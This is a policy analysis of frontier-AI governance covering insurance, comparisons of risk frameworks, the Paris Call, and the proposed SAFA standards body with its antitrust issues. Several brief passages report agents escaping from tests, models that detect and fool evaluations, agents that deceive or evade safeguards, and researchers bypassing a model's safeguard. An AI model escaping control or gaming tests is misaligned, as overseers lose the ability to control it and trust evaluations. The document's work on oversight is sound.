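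Safety is harder to measure in AI than in nuclear power or aviation. INPO can count unplanned shutdowns, and since about 2023 all the plants it follows, including those abroad, have reported the same data. Aviation has accident rates and airworthiness standards. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that AI capabilities change quickly and that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure. An AI version of INPO could therefore give a company a high score based on last year's tests while its new model had an ability that those tests could not detect.

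The absence of accidents is also weak evidence that frontier AI is safe. Analysts can learn a good deal about the next flight from millions of uneventful ones, because the aircraft and routes are mostly the same, but they can learn much less about a more capable model from a few months without accidents after its predecessor's release. Near-misses can help, but only if companies record them in ways that allow comparison.

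Foreign competition is another obstacle. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, nuclear operators formed the World Association of Nuclear Operators to extend peer review across borders. INPO now works with plants in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, as well as some in China. It is encouraging that operators in rival countries have accepted foreign reviewers. But Chinese and American AI models can compete for the same customers, while reactors in China and Illinois don't. An American developer that accepts a costly rule may therefore lose business to a foreign company that hasn't. Rules that could cost developers more sales need more support from other governments.

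Finally, the strongest programmes worked alongside capable regulators. The NRC kept its own inspectors and could close a plant. The FAA joined CAST but could also make CAST's recommendations compulsory, and the SEC can overrule FINRA. No US agency licenses frontier models in a comparable way. An AI industry body would therefore have to do more of the enforcement itself, or rely on someone else who can deny companies something they need.

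### Could insurance hold an industry safety body together?

Insurers could have that power. Operators of US nuclear plants must buy as much private liability insurance as is available. If an accident costs more than that, every licensed operator has to contribute, up to a limit. Reddy explains that this gives each operator a financial reason to care whether the others run their plants safely. The blogger Devanney, a critic of the NRC, calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" and claims that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. If he is right, INPO membership, though voluntary, has been close to compulsory in practice.

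*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars have studied nuclear liability law as a precedent for handling liability for AI catastrophes. Nuclear liability law usually makes the operator responsible for all the harm, limits how much the operator must pay, and requires insurance or a government guarantee.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) develops the idea for frontier AI. Trout argues that a developer has too little financial reason to prevent the worst accidents because it cannot pay out more than it owns. A developer with $50 billion in assets that caused $500 billion of harm, for example, could pay for at most a tenth of it. An insurer that would have to pay for more of the harm has a reason to inspect the developer, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse to cover reckless companies.

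Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's inspections and conditions outweigh this effect. Trout expects insurance to work best for catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers. Customers already punish companies for faulty products, but they have less reason to punish them for endangering strangers.

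Trout wants a law requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. He would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (one owned by its policyholders), because insurers that compete for customers have sometimes set their prices too low or accepted superficial checks. The law would also bar a developer from relying on an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else, because the developer would be checking itself. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but he states that it did not fund the research.

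A mutual of this kind could support an industry safety body much as nuclear insurance supports INPO. It could require developers to accept inspections and set their premiums according to the results. A company that ignored the safety body's guidance would pay more, and one that refused inspection could lose the cover it needed to operate. The other developers would share the cost of an accident, so they would have a reason to support strict inspections, even of a company they might otherwise hope to see fail.

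However, AI insurers would have fewer companies to share the losses. The United States has more than 90 power reactors, so a $100 billion loss split equally among them would come to about $1.1 billion per reactor. Five AI developers would owe $20 billion each. The prospect of owing that much would encourage them to watch one another, but paying it might bankrupt some of them. If they all used a similar method with the same flaw, several could have accidents at once.

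Insurers would also struggle to set premiums, because frontier AI has no record of catastrophic claims. Trout looks at how insurers have priced other catastrophic risks, including nuclear accidents, pandemics and terrorism. But a premium based on a poor estimate could reward the wrong safeguards, and insurers would depend on the same unsettled tests as everyone else. Every policy would also have a coverage limit, above which neither the insurer nor an already bankrupt developer would have any more to lose.

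A national insurance requirement would also be hard to enforce against a foreign developer that released its model for anyone to download. Trout recognises the objection that insurance might crowd out rules that prevent accidents. Nuclear operators had to insure one another, but they also needed a licence from the NRC, which could revoke it, so the industry is not a precedent for relying on insurance alone.

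## How can the existing initiatives be joined into one coherent body of guidance?

The organisations that write guidance on AI safety can connect their work without merging. They would need to use the same terms, show which requirements correspond across their documents, and agree on who keeps the guidance on each subject up to date. They have started on the first two, and in November 2026 several governments and companies promised a shared public repository. But the documents still differ on when a model is too dangerous to release, which is the question developers most need settled.

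### What does each initiative produce?

| Initiative | What it produces | Main subject | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Issue briefs, technical reports, a draft jailbreak scale | Severe risks from frontier models | A common limit on acceptable risk |
| NIST and its AI centre, CAISI | Voluntary frameworks, testing guidance, incident practices | AI in general, with growing work on agents | Fixed capability thresholds |
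| ISO/IEC 42001 | A standard against which auditors can certify a company | How an organisation manages its AI work | Tests for particular dangerous capabilities |
| OECD reporting framework | Companies' published answers to common questions | How companies apply the G7's Hiroshima code | A check that the answers are true |
| MLCommons | Benchmarks and grades | How often chatbots give harmful answers | What a model could do once someone removed its safeguards |
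| Coalition for Secure AI | Open guidance and tools | Protecting AI systems from attackers | Whether the model itself is too dangerous to release |

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima code, a list of eleven voluntary actions for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has collected companies' accounts of how they apply the code. Twenty organisations reported in the first round. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, tests the models themselves. Its AILuminate benchmark sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in twelve categories of hazard and grades it on how often its answers are unsafe. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and others founded the Coalition for Secure AI in 2024.

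The table leaves out the Appia Foundation because confirmed details of its output were not available. It is hosted by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit through which competing companies jointly maintain open-source software. Such a host would be better suited to maintaining shared test code, which needs constant small repairs, than to settling a dispute about acceptable risk.

The overlap is greatest on AI agents. In February 2026 CAISI launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The Coalition for Secure AI also works on agent security, the Frontier Model Forum published its own brief in June, and NIST and two other agencies added their practices for test incidents in October. An engineer securing an agent has to read all of this and decide alone what to do where the advice differs. Incident reporting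 has nearly as much overlap. The Forum's exchange, NIST's voluntary channel, the proposed SAFE exchange and OpenAI's disclosure framework all cover similar events but share no common classification.

The gaps are more serious than the duplicates. None of the initiatives in the table sets a shared limit on acceptable risk, and none appears to be responsible for identifying conflicts between documents. A company could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, get a good grade on AILuminate and answer every OECD question even if no outsider had tested whether its model can break into a power company's network.

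### How well do definitions of serious cyber capability match?

A crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one document to those of another, shows such conflicts. The example below covers cyberattacks and uses the versions available at the end of September 2025: OpenAI's framework of April 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework and the EU Code of Practice. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.

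| Document and level | What the model can do | How the company finds out | What follows | Nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Automated tests, then closer expert tests; an internal group weighs the results | Safeguards before release | Google DeepMind's level 1, in part |
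| OpenAI, Critical | Build working zero-day attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The same | Safeguards during development as well | None |
| Anthropic, cyber operations (no formal level) | Greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Specialised tests before or after release | The company records important results and considers limits on access | Both OpenAI levels, in wording only |
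| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | "Early warning" tests, with an alarm set below the level | An approved safety case before wide release, and stronger security | OpenAI's High, in part |
| EU Code, cyber offence | Enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure | State-of-the-art tests, usually with independent evaluators, against tiers the company sets | No release unless the risk is acceptable; otherwise more safeguards, restriction or withdrawal | None, because it is a category of risk |

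OpenAI's High and Google DeepMind's level 1 are the closest pair, since both lead to extra work before a wide release. But OpenAI describes what the model can do, while Google DeepMind describes how much harm would result. A model that can attack reasonably well-defended companies from start to finish would meet OpenAI's definition, yet it might stay below Google DeepMind's level if defenders had the same model and repaired the flaws first, because expected harm would hardly rise. A model that could not automate an attack but gave a little help to thousands of criminals might reach Google DeepMind's level without meeting OpenAI's definition.

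Google DeepMind's framework has a single level for cyber and no counterpart to OpenAI's Critical level. Under these versions, Google DeepMind would have no equivalent to OpenAI's warning that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical. Anthropic's text mentions some of the same abilities, such as discovering zero-day flaws. But Anthropic listed cyber operations as a subject to investigate, so a model with those abilities triggered no particular safeguard.

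The EU Code is the hardest to compare because it requires every provider to divide risk into measurable tiers but lets each choose its own. OpenAI could use High and Critical, and Google DeepMind could use its single level. A table comparing each company's framework with the Code might therefore show a match in every row even if the companies disagreed about which models to hold back.

Agreeing on definitions would not by itself make test results comparable. Developers often test cyber skills with "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Suppose a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at one exercise. A company that allows one attempt would report a 20% success rate, while another that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success would report about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). To compare results, a reader needs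 to know the number of attempts, the tools the model had, the time limit, and whether the tested version would refuse harmful requests.

A crosswalk also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic has rewritten its policy since September 2025, so anyone applying this crosswalk to a current model would have to check every row first.

### What would it take to connect the documents?

The easiest step is to agree on a shared vocabulary. Before 1999, makers of security tools used their own names for software flaws, so a customer with two tools could not easily tell whether both had found the same flaw. That year MITRE, an American non-profit, began giving each publicly known flaw a single number, which companies and governments now use worldwide. AI has general glossaries, including the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, but they don't define "High" or "severe harm" for safety frameworks. Meetings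 to agree on the terms would cost little. Companies would find it harder to give up labels already written into their policies, but each could keep its own label and publish the common term beside it.

NIST has already produced crosswalks between its general AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and has worked with Singapore and Japan on crosswalks to their guidance. Keeping such tables current takes work. Matching ten documents to one another in pairs requires 45 tables, and a change to one document affects nine of them. If the editors instead match each document to a single reference list, they need only ten tables, and a change to one document affects one table. The reference list would have to be detailed enough to record disagreements, or it would have the same weakness as the EU Code's broad category.

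Version numbers would solve the problem of the outdated row. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, never alters a numbered document after publishing it. It issues a new document and marks the old one as obsolete, so engineers can always find out which text a product followed. A repository of AI guidance could work the same way, with each test result linked to the version of the method that produced it. Storage would cost very little, but an expert would have to decide what is safe to publish. Cybersecurity specialists often publish general advice and keep the details within smaller groups, and the Forum's three tiers for biological test results work similarly. Test software is easier to share. UK AISI has made its testing software, Inspect, available for free since 2024, so other laboratories can run tests on the same code.

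Each subject in the guidance also needs someone responsible for maintaining it. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, publish a list of who maintains each part, so a programmer who finds a fault can look up whom to tell. An AI repository could likewise name maintainers for subjects such as biological tests and agent security, and set a date by which each must review the text. They would need salaries for as long as the guidance is in use, and depending on a single funder can put that work at risk. In April 2025, MITRE's government contract for numbering software flaws came within a day of expiring before officials extended it.

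The same field offers a model for dividing the work. MITRE runs the system for numbering flaws, an association of incident-response teams called FIRST maintains the severity scale, and NIST runs a database that adds analysis. None of the three has to be good at everything, but they depend on one another. When NIST slowed its work in early 2024, thousands of flaws were left waiting for analysis that security teams relied on.

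For frontier AI, the Forum could describe how to run tests for severe risks, since its members have experience running them. The Coalition for Secure AI could take security, and MLCommons could run the benchmarks. NIST's centre and UK AISI could check whether a test measures what its designers claim. Companies should not make that judgement about their own tests. Nobody has imposed such a division, probably because each organisation would have to give up some subjects it would rather keep. SAFA, the planned standards body, would either take over part of this work or become one more initiative to coordinate with the others.

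The last step is to turn the most settled guidance into consensus standards. SPDX, a format for listing the components of a piece of software, is one example. A Linux Foundation project developed it from 2010, and companies were already using it when national standards bodies voted to adopt it as ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. This approach preserves a text that works, but the national bodies join after others have made most of the choices. NIST is trying to bring people in earlier. Since 2025 it has been preparing "zero drafts" and collecting public comments on them before it hands the text to a standards organisation.

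An ordinary ISO standard takes about three years from proposal to publication, far longer than a cyber benchmark stays useful. The standard could therefore specify what a test report must contain, which changes slowly, and refer readers to the repository for the current tests.

### The Paris call and the Dumfries House Principles

The most ambitious promise to connect the work was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November 2026 with about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the French presidency presented it as the first declaration to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response. That overstates how new it was, because sixteen companies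 had already made joint commitments in Seoul in 2024.

Governments published different lists of who had signed the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia). A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out Sakana AI. Canada had said the declaration was open to new endorsements, which would explain the added countries but not Sakana AI's absence.

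The text also differs. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy does not. At least two versions of the declaration, which promises comparable documents, therefore circulated within two days, and none of the three copies has a version number.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Amazon is not listed among either the signatories or the non-signatories, so only three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed. The call therefore covers some leading developers but can't yet be used to compare all of them.

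The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which "could encompass" red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. Global News suggested that comparable information would clarify the cryptic warnings companies issue about their own models. That may be so, but the declaration does not specify a host, a budget, a deadline or the format, or say who decides which findings are sensitive. If each company decides for itself, readers will not know whether it withheld a result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

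The declaration calls rapid alert systems essential, but its signatories commit only to exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They also "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious ones, including signs that serious harm may be coming. The agents that escaped from tests earlier in the year would clearly fall within the declaration's "AI control incidents", so a shared alert system could be useful immediately. Hugging Face signed the declaration, so the system could reach at least one likely victim that the Forum's exchange does not.

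Developers made more specific promises to install ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had asked for more, calling for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

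Critics focused on enforcement. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call has no means of enforcement, and the text sets no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the contents but that the call would never work without regulators to follow it up. He is right that nobody can force a company to submit its results, but a repository could still be useful if it left a blank beside every company that had not reported, so that customers and journalists could see the omission. For that to work, the organisers would first have to set a reporting format.

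Support for comparable evidence extends beyond the signatories. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, recommends coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence", and closer links between incident reports in different countries. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, along with SaferAI and AI Safety Connect, which both endorsed the Paris call. The report does not represent the position of any of them or of any government, but it suggests that Chinese and European specialists could work on a common reporting format even while their governments sign different declarations.

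The report also explains why an alert system would be difficult to build. The researchers used public information to assess how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. An international alert would have no obvious recipient in most of the others.

By contrast, the Dumfries House Principles, launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, deliberately do not prescribe a regulatory system. King Charles had gathered AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and confidential discussions followed with the help of the Ditchley Foundation, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026). There are ten principles, according to Nieuws.nl's *Koning Charles presenteert tien principes voor AI*, and they cover matters such as prudence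 at the frontier, human accountability and a fair distribution of AI's benefits and burdens.

One principle, as quoted by The National, is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". It does not belong in a crosswalk because it gives no trigger, test or action to compare, and a company could endorse it without changing anything. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, accepted that engineers still have to turn the principles into practice by working out who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and how to test and monitor the system.

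The principles may have been easier to agree on because they contain no procedures. Executives from Google DeepMind and Amazon attended the launch reception, although neither Google nor Amazon was on the published lists for the Paris call. Their attendance did not commit the companies to anything. The principles could still help settle what a body of guidance is for, though the King said they could never be the last word.

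### The case against unifying too early

Companies that use different methods can catch each other's errors. Suppose a test for a dangerous capability misses it one time in five. If a second company uses a different test with the same error rate, and the two fail independently, both will miss the capability only one time in 25. If shared guidance makes both companies use the same test, any flaw in that test affects both results. The benefit of variety is smaller in practice because real tests are not fully independent. A model that detects that it is being tested may fool several of them, for example, but a disagreement between two tests is still a reason to investigate.

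A single text is also easier to capture, because a lobbyist would need to win only one argument. In 2006 NIST published a standard for generating the random numbers on which encryption depends, and one of its four methods came from the National Security Agency. The next year two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen the method's constants could hold a secret key to predict its output. NIST did not advise against using the method until 2013, after leaked documents strengthened suspicion that the agency had planted the weakness. Companies around the world had trusted the standard because it came from NIST. A captured text on AI would be more likely to be vague than sabotaged, but it would spread in the same way.

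Keeping many texts lets a company choose the most lenient one and call it good practice. It also causes confusion, which hurts small developers most because they can't pay someone to read everything.

NIST handled the choice better with its encryption standard. In 1997 it invited cryptographers to propose a new one and received 15 acceptable designs. The designers and other experts spent the next few years trying to break them, and in 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design that is still used worldwide. NIST had fixed some requirements at the start, including the sizes of the keys and data blocks, so that everyone could compare the candidates fairly. The bodies that write AI guidance could likewise agree now on terms, incident categories and the contents of a test report, and keep trying out competing tests until there is enough evidence to choose between them.

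## Should the companies set up a single standards body?

A common body could settle how companies test models, report incidents and choose auditors. If the companies selling the models control it, it is less suited to deciding which models may be sold or how fast anyone may develop them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning such a body since the summer of 2026. They first wanted the federal government to oversee it, but decided to go ahead alone when that plan stalled.

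### What did Hassabis propose?

Demis Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind when he published the original plan on 14 July 2026. He stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called on the United States to create a standards body similar to FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American brokers. It would review models in four steps:

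1. The body sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks. Any model that reaches them counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its developer publishes the weights. Other models are exempt.
2. The developer shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model together with federal agencies and the US national laboratories. The tests cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers, and look for signs that an agent deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards.
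4. If someone finds a serious weakness after release, the developer works with the body to fix it.

Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis didn't specify who would decide whether the tests met that standard.

He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. It would update its tests perhaps every three months. Developers would help design the tests at first, but the body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

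The essay proposes a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis went further in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), describing a board with an independent majority. The independent members could then outvote the companies paying for the body, provided the companies didn't also choose those members.

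The thirty-day review period is a maximum, so on a literal reading a developer could hand over its model two days before release and still comply. The review also comes too late for dangers that arise inside a company. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 95% of the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test in July were running an unreleased research model, so a check before release would have missed them.

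Hassabis was responding partly to the US government's improvised decisions in June. After Amazon researchers got past a safeguard on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide overnight and spent about two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners that the government had vetted. A standards body would make such decisions more predictable, but as TechCentral pointed out, the government would keep its export-control powers and could still act outside the agreed process.

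The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day, although Elon Musk of xAI called it only "a good starting point for discussions". Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, was more sceptical of voluntary regimes. He noted that comparable international financial bodies worked because countries that ignored them faced penalties.

### From a federal plan to SAFA

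Hassabis briefed the Trump administration before he published his essay, and he wanted the body to be operating by the end of the year. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the order stalled. According to 李's Chinese-language summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information (*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*), it stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new oversight. Stan (2026) attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration (*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Both explanations may be true. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

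OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave its working name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. SAFA would reportedly:

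- support outside testing of models before release;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made;
- decide who is qualified to audit a developer.

These jobs would fill gaps, such as the lack of a common classification for incidents. But the Frontier Model Forum could take on much of this work, and the reports don't explain why the three companies want a new organisation. One possible reason is that Meta, whose chief executive opposes industry-wide coordination, belongs to the Forum. A person who had worked on Forum matters doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes create one in response to public concern.

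SAFA's planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. CAISI, the US government's centre, already does so, but ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports industry worries that CAISI lacks the money and expertise to examine increasingly complex models. Some members of the working group wanted tests in addition to CAISI's. Extra tests could catch mistakes, but they could also leave a developer with conflicting results and no rule about which one counts. SAFA could avoid this by leaving the tests most relevant to national security to CAISI.

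The list of possible leaders shows how hard it will be to keep SAFA independent. Candidates for chief executive or chair included Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June; Arati Prabhakar, who directed science policy under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. 李 also names two possible scientific advisers, while noting that the working group had not yet approached everyone on its list. One is Beth Barnes, who runs METR, an organisation that might want SAFA's approval as an auditor. The other is Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Few people have the necessary expertise, and many of them already have ties to a developer, an evaluator or the government, so SAFA would need strict rules about who may vote on what.

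In early December 2026, SAFA still seemed to be only a plan. One news aggregator claimed that it had formally launched in early October, but neither the three companies nor a major news organisation appears to have confirmed this. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies that signed the White House accord aim to hire external auditors by 31 December. They will therefore probably choose auditors before SAFA has decided what an auditor should know.

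### Who supports a single body, and who opposes it?

Despite their public arguments, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all want outsiders to test frontier models before release and want a body that can limit access to the most dangerous ones, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). They differ mainly on who should have that power.

Amodei wants the government to have legal authority to block unsafe models. In June he called for a federal agency with that power, similar to the one that regulates aviation. On 30 November he urged Congress to let the government temporarily halt development of a model that had become too powerful to contain easily. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. His company, Anthropic, is nevertheless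 helping to plan SAFA. The two positions are compatible if SAFA writes the technical methods and a government agency decides what happens to a model that fails.

Congress has begun to consider such an agency. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. Two of them would rely on independent organisations to verify that models are safe, and SAFA could have a role in setting those organisations' qualifications. Under the third, the government would do the testing, which would leave SAFA with less to do.

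Zuckerberg argues that each company should take responsibility for its own products. He says customers won't buy a dangerous product, so a company that fails to correct its models' behaviour will fall behind. This argument is much less convincing when the victim isn't a customer, as in the breach of Hugging Face.

Huang disputes the reason for acting at all. In September he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science". But a standards body would also deal with ordinary cyberattacks, and people can support tests for those without believing that AI could cause extinction. Although Meta and Nvidia oppose shared rules, both signed the White House accord later that month and so agreed to have outside auditors.

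Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but objects to a few companies with similar commercial interests writing them. Cohere competes with those companies, and its safety framework came last in SaferAI's assessment, so it has its own reasons to resist a demanding standard. But Gomez is right that the same rule can burden companies very differently. If a review cost a hypothetical $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.1% of its revenue, while one with $200 million would pay 10%. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models would protect most small companies, but not one whose model had just caught up with the leading models.

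Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, have a related worry that they might have to follow rules they had no part in writing. Meta and many of these developers will reportedly be outside SAFA's first round of evaluations, but its standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Hassabis wanted open-source representatives on the board, but it isn't known whether SAFA's founders have kept that idea.

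Testing before release is also more important for open models because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so the fourth step of Hassabis's plan, fixing problems after release, would be much less effective. Some Chinese developers disagree with this approach. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, argues that security comes from wide access to AI, not from technical barriers, and he released his company's latest model openly. Hassabis didn't explain how an American body could make such a developer submit to tests. Banning the model from the US market wouldn't prevent people elsewhere from using it.

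Several public interest groups want rules that the companies can't control. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules but insists that the government set mandatory, enforceable standards. The consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on 12 November, accusing them of building systems that they don't know how to control, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The lawsuit is not about SAFA, but plaintiffs who call the companies' conduct "blatantly illegal" are unlikely to trust the same companies to police it.

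### When may competitors agree on safety?

The main US competition law, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They usually treat technical standards more leniently, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition, because a good standard can make products safer and easier to compare. The table ranks some possible agreements between AI companies, but only roughly, since a court would look at the details.

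| The companies agree to | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warn one another about jailbreaks and attacks | Low | They exchange technical information, not prices or release plans |
| Use the same tests and report format | Low, if competitors can take part | Each company still decides what to release |
| Withhold any model that exceeds a common danger threshold | Medium | The companies that set the threshold could use it to exclude rivals |
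| Do no more than the common standard requires | High | They stop competing to be safer |
| Slow development or limit what models can do | High | Customers get fewer or less capable products |

An agreement to slow down is riskier because competition lawyers look first at whether companies are reducing output, and only then at their motives. John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge thinks the AI companies have made things harder for themselves by talking about slowing down. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he suggests that they could have emphasised joint safety procedures, with later releases as a side effect.

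The Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument in 1978. A society of professional engineers had barred its members from competing on price, saying that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that competitors could not defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself was harmful. An AI company could reply that a catastrophe would be far worse than a badly built bridge, but on the Court's reasoning it would have to make that argument to Congress rather than to a court.

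David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. He argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition. He also relies on a doctrine that permits a restriction if it is a necessary part of legitimate cooperation. For example, companies testing a new safeguard together might agree not to release the models involved until they had the results. An open-ended limit on all their models would be harder to justify under this doctrine.

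OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed something close to such a limit on 22 November. He wants developers to agree not to cross common limits until researchers can understand and monitor AI well enough. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, one measure would be perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Such a limit might be good for safety, but it is also an agreement not to build a better product. The same is true of the provision in Hassabis's plan that would let the standards body coordinate a slowdown.

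On 18 September, four people who pay for AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they cited as evidence the public support that rival leaders gave to Amodei's essay on 12 September. Several executives praising the same essay is weak evidence of a binding deal, and minutes of a meeting at which they set a common limit would be much stronger.

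Companies can also break the law by agreeing to do too little for safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A standards body for AI should therefore make clear that its rules are a minimum that any member may exceed.

### What happened in *ASME v. Hydrolevel*?

A standards body can break competition law even if its leaders have done nothing wrong. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a safety code for boilers that many US states and cities have made law. In the 1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, developed a new device for shutting off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, the dominant maker of such devices, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code.

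In 1971 he and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, complied with the code. The chairman then prepared the reply, which implied that such a device was unsafe. The reply went out on ASME's letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's salespeople used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers. Hydrolevel later went out of business.

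In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that ASME was liable, although ASME had neither approved the scheme nor profited from it. The volunteers had used authority that ASME gave them, and the Court reasoned that liability would encourage ASME to prevent such abuse.

SAFA could have the same problem if engineers from its founding companies interpreted its standards. One of them might be asked whether a competitor's test was good enough a few weeks before both companies planned to release a model. Publishing the standard would not be enough, because Hydrolevel was harmed by a letter about what the standard meant. Anyone whose employer had a stake in the answer would have to stay out of the decision, and SAFA would have to publish its interpretations with reasons.

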